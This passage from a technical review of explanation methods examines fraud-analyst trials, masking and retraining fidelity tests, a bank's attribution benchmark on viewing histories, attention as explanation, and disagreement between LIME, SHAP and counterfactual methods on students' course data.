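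Suppose analysts review 100 payments of equal value, 15 of them fraudulent, and miss 8 frauds and block 10 honest customers. The share lost is (24 + 8)/340, or 9.4%. The real analysts performed at about this level, whatever they saw:

| Information shown | Accuracy (Jesus and colleagues) | Seconds per payment (Jesus and colleagues) | Accuracy (Amarasinghe and colleagues) | Seconds per payment (Amarasinghe and colleagues) | Revenue lost (Amarasinghe and colleagues) |
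|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With random details | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant details | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

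The score saved time in both trials and also improved accuracy in the later one. Most of the later trial's time savings came from fewer escalations, each of which counted as ten extra minutes. Explanations slowed the analysts down without significantly improving accuracy or revenue, and genuine explanations did no better than fake ones.

The accuracy figures from the two trials are hard to compare because half the payments were fraudulent in the earlier trial and only 15% in the later one. Approving every payment in the later trial would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. In the earlier trial, the same habit of approving most payments would have been right only half the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the higher fraud rate put analysts used to seeing little fraud at a disadvantage.

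Explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, although their decisions were no better. They also noticed something was wrong with the fake explanations, since they rated the quality of the information far lower. But they didn't escalate more payments, and their results hardly changed.

The results of these trials may not generalise far. Only three analysts took part, although they were the whole team available for this work. They went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results, and they received no feedback that might have helped them learn to use the explanations. The trials included only payments for which the model's prediction was uncertain. The explanations also listed details of a payment instead of pointing to particular earlier events, so we can't tell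 from these trials whether directing an analyst to the enrolment in sequence B would lead to better decisions.

In interviews after the later trial, one analyst said that ignoring explanations that made no sense made their work faster. Another had read every explanation carefully and checked it against the data. They wanted explanations that were easier to verify and suggested showing how accurate the explanations had been for earlier transactions.

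## Ten attribution methods tested on viewing histories

Bento and colleagues could not compare TimeSHAP's explanations with the true explanations, because those are unknown. Auditors therefore usually rely on masking tests, which remove the events that an explanation ranks highest and check how the score changes.

Sarpong and Commey note that different versions of the masking test can disagree. One version removes the top-ranked inputs and counts a large fall in the score as success, while another keeps only those inputs and counts a small fall as success. Suppose an explanation of the invented account, which scored 0.85, ranks the enrolment as the most important event. Removing the enrolment cuts the score to 0.20, a good result. Keeping only the enrolment cuts it to 0.10, a poor result, because the model gives a high score only when both events are present.

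### Inputs the model has never seen

When a model is trained only on complete histories, masking an event produces an input unlike its training data. If the score then falls, the cause may be the missing event or the unusual input.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the original network's accuracy fell mainly because the damaged photographs were unlike those it was trained on. Kim and Park's test, which ranked TimeSHAP no higher than third, also replaced cells with averages and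 may have the same weakness.

One response is to make the replacements more realistic. *GRAIL* (2026) describes a method that replaces removed values with generated ones that fit the rest of the series. Its explanations beat those of twelve other methods on data such as heart traces, but it probably benefited because the test used the same kind of generator to remove values. Another response is to change the training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts a masking test as valid only if the model's training included masked inputs.

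### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' own answer was to train a new model for every test. Their procedure, remove-and-retrain, has four steps:

1. Calculate attributions for every example in the training and test data.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of each example, say 10%, with a constant.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data, and compare this with the accuracy after random removal.

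They checked the procedure on artificial data in which only four of the 16 inputs carried information, and deliberately ranked the inputs backwards. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst possible ranking look good, but with retraining it held until all 12 useless inputs were gone. On photographs, integrated gradients and two other common methods did no better than random rankings.

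This kind of test requires considerable computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three image collections, which took 540 modified datasets and five training runs for each setting. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal, with three runs each, for a total of 120 runs. That was too many for ImageNet, so the paper used a smaller collection.

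Retraining can also give the wrong answer. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes how the pattern of gaps can reveal the outcome. Suppose an explanation method masks enrolments in stolen accounts and logins in honest ones. The retrained model can tell the accounts apart by what is missing, so its accuracy stays high even if the method chose the right events.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring an attribution map improved its result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring can't add information about the model, so the improvement must come from the shape of the mask. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28% after removing one random block of the same size. A method that marks consecutive events in a customer's history might gain a similar advantage over one that marks scattered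 events.

Zheng and colleagues proposed a test that needs less computation. They train one stand-in model on randomly masked inputs, use it for every explanation method, and never mask a larger share of the input than they masked in training. To check the test, they added increasing amounts of noise to attributions from integrated gradients, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. On sensor records from boilers, they kept the parts marked as important and masked some of the rest. The resulting ranking correlated with the correct one at 0.86, compared with 0.36 for remove-and-retrain and 0.22 for ordinary masking. The check assumes that the original attributions were good, since adding noise to a useless explanation wouldn't make it worse.

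### Data with planted causes

Researchers can also generate data in which they know which values determine the outcome. For *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated artificial time series, each a grid of 50 features by 50 time steps. They raised the values in part of each grid for one class, lowered them for the other, and trained networks to tell the classes apart.

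Most explanation methods found the right time steps but marked nearly every detail within them. In a bank's data, this would mean finding the right event but attributing the decision to the amount when the model had reacted to the place. Ismail and colleagues also found that a steep fall in accuracy after masking was poor evidence of a correct explanation, because the methods that produced the steepest falls mostly did worst at finding the planted cells. Scoring the time steps first and then the details within them helped somewhat, raising a measure of overlap with the planted cells from 0.33 to 0.40 in one dataset.

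Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, showed the conflict between the two kinds of test more clearly. They planted a single pattern in each series and made it stronger or longer in one of two classes. Explanations for the class with the stronger or longer pattern were better in seven of eight datasets when judged by the planted location, but worse in six of eight when judged by masking. The correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291.

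This doesn't prove that masking was wrong. A planted pattern shows where the information is, but the model may use only part of it. If a series jumps to a higher level, for example, the model may need only the edge of the jump to recognise it. An explanation that marked only the edge would then have high fidelity but overlap little with the planted pattern. *AnchorMoE* (2026) uses planted patterns for artificial data and a retraining test for real data, where nobody knows the cause.

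### How the Capital One benchmark works

Pandey and colleagues, who work at the American bank Capital One, published their benchmark in September 2026. Like Zheng and colleagues, they use a stand-in model trained on masked inputs. They train two copies of each network. Model A learns from complete histories and supplies the attributions. Model B has the same design, but its training replaces each event with zeros with a probability of 5%, so it learns to predict from histories with gaps. The test then runs as follows:

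1. Rank the events in each test history by model A's attributions.
2. Divide them into groups of 5%, from the highest-ranked to the lowest. A history of 100 events gives 20 groups of five.
3. Mask one group at a time and record the probability that model B predicts.
4. Average the results for each group over the test histories.
5. Calculate the correlation between the groups' attributions and the probabilities.

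If $\bar\phi_g$ is the average attribution of group $g$, $y_g$ is the average probability after masking it, and $\bar\phi$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over all groups, the fidelity score is

$$c_f=\frac{\sum_g(\bar\phi_g-\bar\phi)(y_g-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_g(\bar\phi_g-\bar\phi)^2\;\sum_g(y_g-\bar y)^2}}$$

The best possible score is −1, because masking important events should lower the probability. A made-up case with four groups shows the calculation:

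| Group | Average attribution | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.02 | 0.78 |

Here $c_f$ is about −0.99. It would be exactly the same if the four probabilities were 0.7950, 0.7965, 0.7975 and 0.7978, even though masking would then barely change the prediction.

The bank's researchers used public data instead of customer records. KuaiRand-1k records activity on a short-video app, and the models predict whether somebody will watch the latest video for at least 18 seconds. Pandey and colleagues used histories of 100 and 1,000 events from this dataset. MovieLens-1M contains film ratings, and the models predict the next film from the previous 200.

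The benchmark includes integrated gradients, KernelSHAP, LIME and seven other methods. GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between baseline inputs and the actual input. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the actual input with its activity on a baseline input, and DeepLIFT-SHAP averages this comparison over several baselines. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Attention tracing follows the raw attention weights back from the last event through all the layers, while Grad-SAM multiplies attention weights by gradients. TimeSliver is a separate model that calculates attributions as part of its prediction.

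### Results by method, model and dataset

Pandey and colleagues ran the gradient and masking methods only on a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring events through learned filters. They ran the attention methods on a standard transformer and two transformers designed for recommendations (SASRec and BERT4Rec).

| Model | Method | Videos, 100 events | Videos, 1,000 events | Films, 200 events |
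|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Integrated gradients | −0.972 | −0.908 | −0.952 |
| Convolutional | GradientSHAP | −0.986 | −0.940 | −0.792 |
| Convolutional | DeepLIFT | −0.976 | −0.934 | −0.799 |
| Convolutional | DeepLIFT-SHAP | −0.976 | −0.934 | −0.799 |
| Convolutional | KernelSHAP | −0.978 | −0.823 | −0.867 |
| Convolutional | LIME | −0.582 | −0.224 | −0.897 |
| Convolutional | Grad-CAM | +0.067 | +0.458 | +0.021 |
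| Standard transformer | Attention tracing | +0.930 | +0.178 | −0.951 |
| Standard transformer | Grad-SAM | −0.825 | −0.308 | −0.986 |
| SASRec | Attention tracing | +0.375 | +0.142 | −0.032 |
| SASRec | Grad-SAM | −0.948 | −0.983 | −0.904 |
| BERT4Rec | Attention tracing | −0.746 | −0.529 | −0.944 |
| BERT4Rec | Grad-SAM | −0.881 | −0.923 | −0.961 |
| TimeSliver | Its own attributions | −0.961 | −0.888 | −0.841 |
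| – | Random ranking | −0.071 | +0.064 | −0.012 |

On the convolutional network, only integrated gradients scored below −0.9 in all three settings. Pandey and colleagues conclude that it and GradientSHAP are the most reliable everywhere, but GradientSHAP did worse than both KernelSHAP and LIME on films. DeepLIFT and DeepLIFT-SHAP have identical scores, so the benchmark effectively compared nine methods. The scores probably match because one method used a baseline of zeros and the other used baselines very close to zero.

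Raw attention gave the most extreme contrast between short videos and films. On short video histories, the standard transformer scored +0.930, which means that masking the events with the most attention tended to lower the probability least. An auditor would have done better to reverse the ranking. On films, a network of the same design showed the opposite pattern, with a score of −0.951.

Grad-SAM did much better than raw attention on nearly every model, but on the standard transformer its score weakened unevenly as histories grew longer: −0.825 with 100 events, −0.946 with 300, −0.368 with 500, −0.666 with 750 and −0.308 with 1,000. Pandey and colleagues blame the requirement that attention weights add up to 1. With 1,000 events the average weight is only 0.001, and the weights become more alike. This can't be the whole explanation, because SASRec and BERT4Rec use the same kind of weights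 and scored −0.983 and −0.923 on histories of that length.

The table also doesn't show whether integrated gradients is better than Grad-SAM, because the two methods weren't tested on the same model. A bank that scores its customers with a transformer would have to make that comparison itself.

### Noise, recency and popularity

Real histories have gaps and errors, so Pandey and colleagues randomly deleted between 5% and 25% of the events and recalculated the attributions for the rest. For the methods that had passed the fidelity test, the correlation between old and new attributions never fell by more than 25%. Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT-SHAP changed least. DeepLIFT was among the methods that changed most, which is odd because its fidelity scores were identical to those of DeepLIFT-SHAP. Stability is useful only alongside fidelity, since a method that gave every history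 the same ranking would be perfectly stable.

They also examined whether the methods simply favour recent events. On the video data, integrated gradients and TimeSliver spread importance fairly evenly over the history. On the film data, both gave more importance to recent events, and integrated gradients gave markedly more to the last ten. This fits the tasks, because a person's latest films are a good guide to the next one. Grad-SAM on BERT4Rec concentrated on recent videos in short histories but showed a different pattern in long ones.

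The popularity test compared how often each item appeared in the training data with its average attribution. The correlations were between −0.146 and +0.110, so the methods don't seem to give items higher attributions merely for being common. Pandey and colleagues go too far in inferring that the attributions reflect people's true preferences. The video data has about 457,000 videos and only 100 users, so most videos can have had only a few viewers, and their average attributions are probably too noisy to correlate strongly with anything.

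### Weaknesses of the test

A score near −1 says little about any one person's explanation, because it comes from about 20 points, each an average over tens of thousands of histories. Suppose the test data contained only two people:

| Fall in probability after masking | Person A | Person B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked group | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Lowest-ranked group | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

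The averages look right even though person B's explanation is backwards. Someone contesting a blocked payment needs to know whether their own explanation is correct, so a bank would have to report how the results vary between people.

Another limitation is that the attributions explain a different model from model B. Two networks of the same design can learn to rely on different events, so a weak score may mean that the explanation is bad or that the models differ. A strong score is more informative, because a method is unlikely to predict model B's behaviour that well by accident. A difference between the models would also tend to push the score towards zero, so it probably doesn't account for the +0.930.

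In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) avoid the stand-in by training the deployed model itself to handle masked inputs. In each training batch, they leave half the examples intact and mask a random share of the tokens in the other half, from 0% to 100%. They then run a statistical check for signs that masked inputs are still unfamiliar to the model. They tried this on 16 text datasets. A bank could do something similar if it were willing to change how it trains its model.

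Even with 5% random masking, some 5% masks almost never occur in training. If the top-ranked group is somebody's last ten films, the test removes all ten at once, which random masking would do to about one history in ten trillion. Model B has learned to handle scattered gaps, but it may react differently when all the recent films are missing.

The benchmark also discards the direction of an effect. The gradient methods produce a separate attribution for each number in an event's vector, and Pandey and colleagues combine these by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. The result is never negative, so an event that strongly lowers the probability looks the same as one that raises it. In a credit score, a missed payment would look the same as years of punctual ones. Madsen and colleagues keep positive and negative contributions apart for this reason.

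Another problem is redundancy. If two events carry the same information, masking either one alone may change nothing, so both will appear unimportant in the test. Madsen and colleagues recalculate the attributions after each round of masking, so the remaining copy can move up the ranking. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) objects more broadly that one number per event can't express how an earlier event changes the effect of a later one.

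Finally, the video results come from 100 of the dataset's 1,000 users. Pandey and colleagues cut the data to save computing and checked that the models still predicted about as well as published ones, but this check didn't test the explanations. The roughly 92,000 short test histories all come from the same 100 people, so they are far less varied than that many histories from different people would be.

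### Whether attention explains anything

The attention results are relevant to the dispute that Jain and Wallace began in 2019 when they showed, among other things, that attention often correlated weakly with gradients. Madsen and colleagues object to this kind of comparison because it requires assuming that the other measure, here gradients, is itself faithful.

*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) summarises Wiegreffe and Pinter's response to the finding that very different attention weights could give the same prediction. They argued that a model may have several valid explanations, so finding a second set of weights does not discredit the first, and that ordinary training seldom produces the artificial alternatives. They proposed simpler checks, such as replacing the learned weights with equal ones. If the model predicts just as well, the learned weights explain little about its predictions.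 They also suggested retraining the model from several random starting points to see how much the weights vary naturally.

*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a more modest use of attention weights, which is to help developers spot a model that focuses on the wrong part of its input. The weights only need to be roughly right for that, but an explanation given to a customer has to be right about particular events.

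A small calculation shows how attention can mislead. Suppose a network has one attention layer, and multiplies the averaged event vectors $v_j$ by its final weights $w$. The total before conversion to a probability is

$$w\cdot\sum_j\alpha_jv_j=\sum_j\alpha_j\,(w\cdot v_j)$$

so an event's contribution depends on its attention weight $\alpha_j$ and on $w\cdot v_j$, which is how strongly the final weights respond to it:

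| Event | Attention weight | Response | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Enrolment | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The login gets four times as much attention as the enrolment but contributes only a fifth as much to the total. The gradient of the total with respect to an attention weight equals the response in the third column. Multiplying the weights by their gradients, as Grad-SAM does, therefore recovers the true contributions in this simple network. The calculation is not exact in deeper networks, because they mix the events between layers, but this example may help explain why Grad-SAM did so much better in the benchmark.

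The benchmark doesn't fully support either side. Raw attention ranked events well for two of the three transformers on films, but almost exactly backwards for one of them on short video histories. Since the same design produced both results, the type of network alone doesn't show whether its attention can serve as an explanation.

### Attention as explanation at Capital One and Meta

Companies have nevertheless used attention to explain large systems. In *FinTRec*, Katariya, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a transformer that chooses advertisements and services for Capital One's customers, developed with data on more than 30 million people. They say that explaining the effect of individual visits is essential to comply with rules such as fair-lending laws. They use average attention weights and Grad-SAM to find the important visits.

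Katariya and colleagues conclude that a model can predict almost as well from a few visits as from the whole history. They base this on models trained on only the visits that these methods ranked highest. Compared with the full model, a standard measure of ranking accuracy was 4% lower with only the most important visit, 5% lower with only the second most important, and 2% lower with both.

Katariya and colleagues did not compare the chosen visits with randomly chosen ones, which might have done nearly as well. The full model also receives a summary of three years of transactions and payments. The paper doesn't specify whether the smaller models kept that summary. If they did, the visits may have contributed very little. Even if the chosen visits predict well, the full model may have relied on others. Katariya and colleagues had not yet tried integrated gradients or GradientSHAP on the bank's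 data. Three of them later worked on the 2026 benchmark, which tested both methods on the public viewing histories.

*SlimPer* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta model that ranks posts and videos on Instagram from thousands of a user's past actions. The paper makes a more direct claim, using the model's attention weights to list the actions that most influenced each recommendation. The evidence is spot checks and average attention patterns over 200 requests with 5,000 events each. The lower layers spread their attention over most of the history, while the upper layers concentrated on roughly the latest 400 events.

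SlimPer's attention is more likely to be informative than an ordinary transformer's because every layer goes back to the original event vectors, so the events do not become more mixed from one layer to the next. But each vector already includes information about neighbouring events, and later calculations can amplify or discard what the attention step selected. The attention patterns show which events received the most weight, but Wang and colleagues report no test of whether the ranking depended on those events. They could test this by ranking the same 200 requests again without those events, and once more without an equal number chosen at random.

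## Students' click records, where explanation methods disagree

A masking test can show which of several explanations is most faithful to the model, but few schools would run one. A teacher who asks why a model expects a student to fail will probably see only one method's explanation, and another method might have given different reasons. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, for which they interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict.

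Two studies compared explanation methods on courses at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues (2022) tested five methods on five online courses. In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022) tested two methods on nine courses and asked university teachers which explanations they trusted.

### From clicks to a predicted failure

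The five courses ran between 2013 and 2015 and lasted 10 to 15 weeks. Two were versions of a signal processing course, and the others covered geomatics, African cities and microcontrollers. The records covered almost 76,000 students, many of whom dropped out early. Swamy and colleagues used a logistic regression on grades from the first two weeks to find these students, and removed anyone whose predicted probability of failing was above 99%, which left 19,805 students.

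They turned the remaining students' video plays, pauses and quiz submissions into 42 features for each week. Three describe how regularly a student works, 13 engagement (such as time spent on quizzes), 22 how the student plays videos, and four participation (such as watching videos in the scheduled week). A ten-week course gives 420 inputs per student. The features keep the order of the weeks but lose most of the order of clicks within each week.

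The model is a recurrent network that goes through the weeks forwards and backwards and outputs the probability of passing. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on students who passed and on students who failed) was above 90% in every course. For the main comparisons it had data from the entire course, so its predictions would have come too late to help the students. The explanation methods might agree to a different extent on earlier predictions, such as those made in week three.

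The counterfactual methods took 30 minutes per student, so the comparison covered 100 students from each course. Half had passed and half had failed, and they were spread over the range of predicted probabilities.

### Five ways to explain one prediction

| Method | How it examines the prediction |
|---|---|
| LIME | Changes the student's features slightly many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions |
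| KernelSHAP | Estimates Shapley values from random on-off patterns, filling gaps with values from other students |
| PermutationSHAP | Estimates Shapley values by going through the features in one order and then in reverse |
| DiCE | Searches for several different counterfactual explanations |
| CEM | Searches for features that have to be absent for the prediction to stay the same |

Swamy and colleagues converted every result into importance scores between 0 and 1. For LIME and the two SHAP methods, they dropped the minus signs and rescaled the numbers. For CEM, they multiplied the change in each feature by that feature's standard deviation.

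After these conversions, as in Pandey and colleagues' benchmark, the scores no longer show the direction of an effect. Multiplying by the standard deviation also gives higher CEM scores to features that vary a lot between students, so some of the disagreement with other methods may come from the conversion.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two methods explain the same invented student as follows, with each set of scores adding up to 1:

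| Feature | Method A | Rank | Method B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on quizzes | 0.40 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Videos watched | 0.25 | 2 | 0.08 | 5 |
| Weekend clicks | 0.15 | 3 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Delay in starting lectures | 0.10 | 4 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Pauses | 0.06 | 5 | 0.12 | 4 |
| Number of sessions | 0.04 | 6 | 0.20 | 3 |

Only time on quizzes is in both methods' top three. A teacher given method A's explanation would encourage the student to watch more videos, while one given method B's would tell the student to start lectures sooner.

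Swamy and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the complete rankings:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between a feature's two ranks and $n$ is the number of features. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. They also used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the scores themselves. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two lists of scores and $M$ is their average, it is

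$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

This measure ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no features in common. The nine-course study added Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features in both top lists divided by the number in at least one of them.

The data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' interviews would probably have objected to the Jensen-Shannon distance, since 24 of the 25 said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures, one of which is also Spearman's correlation. For the invented student, the measures come out like this:

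| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that both methods chose | 0.33 |
| Jaccard similarity | Features in both top threes, divided by features in either | 0.20 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top three with the same position in both | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features in the same order | 0.47 |
| Spearman's correlation | Complete rankings | −0.09 |
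| Jensen-Shannon distance | Scores | 0.39 |

The remaining two measures also require the methods to agree on direction. Sign agreement counts a shared feature only if it pushes the prediction the same way in both explanations, and signed rank agreement also requires the feature to have the same rank in both.

These numbers all need to be compared with chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the five features each method ranked highest, but their data on criminal defendants had only seven features. Two random sets of five out of seven share 71% of their features on average, so feature agreement has to be well above 71% to mean much.

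### Whether the method or the course mattered more

In the first signal processing course, the five methods' top-five lists contained 13 different features between them, on a scale from 5 (complete agreement) to 25 (complete disagreement). LIME gave high scores to a few features, all from the second half of the course, while CEM also picked out behaviour in the first week. The two SHAP methods gave nearly identical results, as expected.

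Swamy and colleagues then reduced each set of scores to two numbers and plotted the results for all five courses. The points clustered by method rather than by course. LIME was also far from the other methods in every course, as measured by rank correlations and distances. The team concluded that the choice of method affects an explanation much more than the model or the data.

The clusters are weaker evidence for this than they look. All five models have the same design and 42 features, and they may well rely on similar behaviour. If so, a good method should give similar explanations in every course. The conflict between methods on a single model is the stronger finding, because if the methods all measure the same thing, at most one of their rankings can be right.

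LIME's disagreement with the other methods may also depend on its settings. In Krishna and colleagues' tests on tables and news articles, LIME tended to agree with the other methods more than KernelSHAP did. On photographs divided into regions, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.

The nine-course study used 110 weekly features and kept LIME's default limit of ten features per explanation. Almost every input therefore scores zero, so LIME ranks most inputs arbitrarily and its complete rankings will correlate poorly with any others. Swamy and colleagues found that when they compared only the top ten features, one method's explanations of different courses were more alike than two methods' explanations of the same course. When they compared complete rankings, even LIME's explanations of different courses did not correlate with each other. Whether the method matters more than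 the course therefore depends partly on how one measures agreement.

The two methods also sometimes disagreed about the direction of a feature's effect. In one pair of courses, LIME counted early quiz attempts in a student's favour, while SHAP counted them against the student.

### Checking explanations against the course plan

These comparisons don't show which method was right. To look for evidence, Swamy and colleagues used the signal processing course, where the instructor had mapped which weeks build on earlier ones. They trained new models to predict whether a student would do better than average on one week's assignment, then checked whether the explanations highlighted the weeks that taught the necessary skills.

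Week 4 is a prerequisite for week 5, and LIME, PermutationSHAP and CEM all gave it some importance in their explanations for week 5. Weeks 5 and 6 are prerequisites for week 9, but LIME highlighted weeks 7 to 9 instead, and the other two methods gave weeks 5 and 6 moderate importance at best. The methods may have picked out week 4 mainly because it comes just before week 5, rather than because it is a prerequisite.

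Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also predict grades well without using prerequisites. An explanation that highlighted week 8 would then be more faithful to the model than one that matched the course plan, so this test measures plausibility.

### What educators trusted

For the nine-course study, Swamy and colleagues interviewed 26 university science and engineering teachers, five of them in a pilot. Each of the other 21 considered two courses. They first chose the behaviour they thought best separated passing from failing students, then saw three unlabelled explanations, averaged over students. One came from LIME and one from SHAP. The third came from a counterfactual method, but the researchers had deliberately made it wrong by switching some signs of success into signs of failure.

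The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of teachers:

| Course | Trusted SHAP most | Trusted LIME most | Trusted the wrong explanation most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional programming, partly taught in class | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Functional programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| **Total** | **17** | **13** | **12** |

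Teachers picked the wrong explanation 12 times out of 42, compared with the 14 expected from random choice. Three of the 21 teachers preferred the same method for both courses, which is about how many would do so if their two choices were unrelated. They were therefore probably judging each explanation by its content and had no consistent preference for a method.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that teachers trusted explanations that confirmed their existing beliefs. Their evidence is thin, because the features that teachers had chosen beforehand matched their preferred explanation in only 26% of cases. The teachers were also told that numerical analysis had few quizzes and geomatics had many, but the paper reports 9.14 quizzes per video for numerical analysis and 3.89 for geomatics. The teachers may therefore have judged these explanations against a false description.

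Even so, 18 of the 21 suggested at least one way to improve a course, such as spreading quizzes more evenly or shortening videos. It is unclear how much the explanations contributed, because the study did not test whether experienced teachers would have had the same ideas after seeing a random list of features. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' trial, fraud analysts did as well with fake explanations as with real ones.

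### How accurate explanations can conflict

Explanation methods can disagree even when each describes the model accurately. Suppose a model starts every student's score at 0.10, then adds 0.10 for each hour per week spent on quizzes, up to five hours, and 0.02 for each video watched per week. It predicts a pass if the score is 0.50 or higher. A student who spends six hours a week on quizzes and watches five videos scores 0.70.

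| Question | Quiz hours | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| How would a small change affect the score? (LIME) | No effect | +0.02 per video |
| Why is the score higher than that of an average student with one hour and four videos? (SHAP) | +0.40 | +0.02 |
| Why is it lower than that of a top student with five hours and ten videos? (SHAP) | 0 | −0.10 |
| What would turn the pass into a fail? (DiCE) | Fewer than three hours | Nothing, even with no videos |

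Every row is correct. Quiz hours come first in two rows because the first five hours were essential, and don't matter in the other two because an extra hour beyond five adds nothing. The two SHAP explanations differ only in their baseline input, but videos raise the score in one and lower it in the other.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves more generally that no single method can approximate a model well in every neighbourhood of an input. The first row of the table describes a very small neighbourhood and the second a much larger one. *GRANITE* (2026) traces conflicts to how a method masks features and how it counts their joint effects. In its example, one feature has a simple linear effect but still gets different scores because it is related to other features in the data.

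Sarpong and Commey conclude that a conflict between methods provides information about the model only if the methods make the same assumptions. They recommend checking that both methods explain the same output and inputs, comparing their baselines and rules for missing values, and then rerunning each with more samples to see how much of the difference is noise. Any conflict that remains is worth reporting. By this standard, the gap between LIME and SHAP in the student studies provides little information about the models used there.

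### Picking a convenient reason

Several accurate explanations may be worse than one for the person affected by a decision. A university that wanted to deny the invented student extra tutoring could point to their quiz hours, and one that wanted to sell more video lessons could point to the missing videos. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that whoever provides an explanation can choose the one that suits their interests, and that courts and regulators will struggle to tell whether the chosen explanation is acceptable. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the example of Bob, who says he prefers explanations with few changes but presents one with more, because the shorter one would reveal that the decision depended on gender.

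Masking tests can rule out bad methods. In Pandey and colleagues' benchmark, some rankings were no better than random. The 2022 paper therefore goes too far in saying there is no objective reason to prefer one explanation to another. But a fidelity test would not settle the choice among the four rows above, because all four are accurate.

Requiring organisations to fix their method and baseline in advance, and to publish both, would remove much of this freedom, but they could still choose the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found across 24 datasets that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions, especially when one was based on decision trees and the other was not. A lender could therefore choose between two equally accurate models partly on the basis of the explanations they would produce.

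People can also end up with a convenient explanation without meaning to. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

### Whether agreement is a sign of reliability

Several methods can support the same explanation and all be wrong. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, notes this, though it treats strong disagreement as a warning. The two SHAP methods in the student study, for example, estimate the same quantity, so their agreement suggests that the sampling worked, but an unsuitable baseline would distort both results.

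Agreement between two models is a different test. Uddin and Aziz (2026), in *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, used it to combine a recurrent network with XGBoost, a large collection of decision trees. The data was a public set of 590,540 online payments. For each payment, they calculated the rank correlation $A$ between the two models' attributions for the most important features, and combined the models' scores as

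$$p = w f_{\text{network}} + (1-w) f_{\text{trees}}$$

The weight $w$ rose from 0.5 towards 0.7 as agreement increased, and was 0.6 when $A$ was negative. The reported accuracy improved slightly on one measure but not on two others.

Uddin's revised study, *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), withdrew those results because the original had used test data to set up the weighting. The new version fixed every setting beforehand and tested the models on later payments than those used in training. It also allowed the rule to learn how much to trust each model. The scores below measure how well a method finds fraud without raising false alarms, with 1 as the maximum:

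| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Weights based on agreement | 0.5045 |
| Learned weights that ignore agreement | 0.5046 |
| Fixed weights, 15% for the network | 0.5027 |
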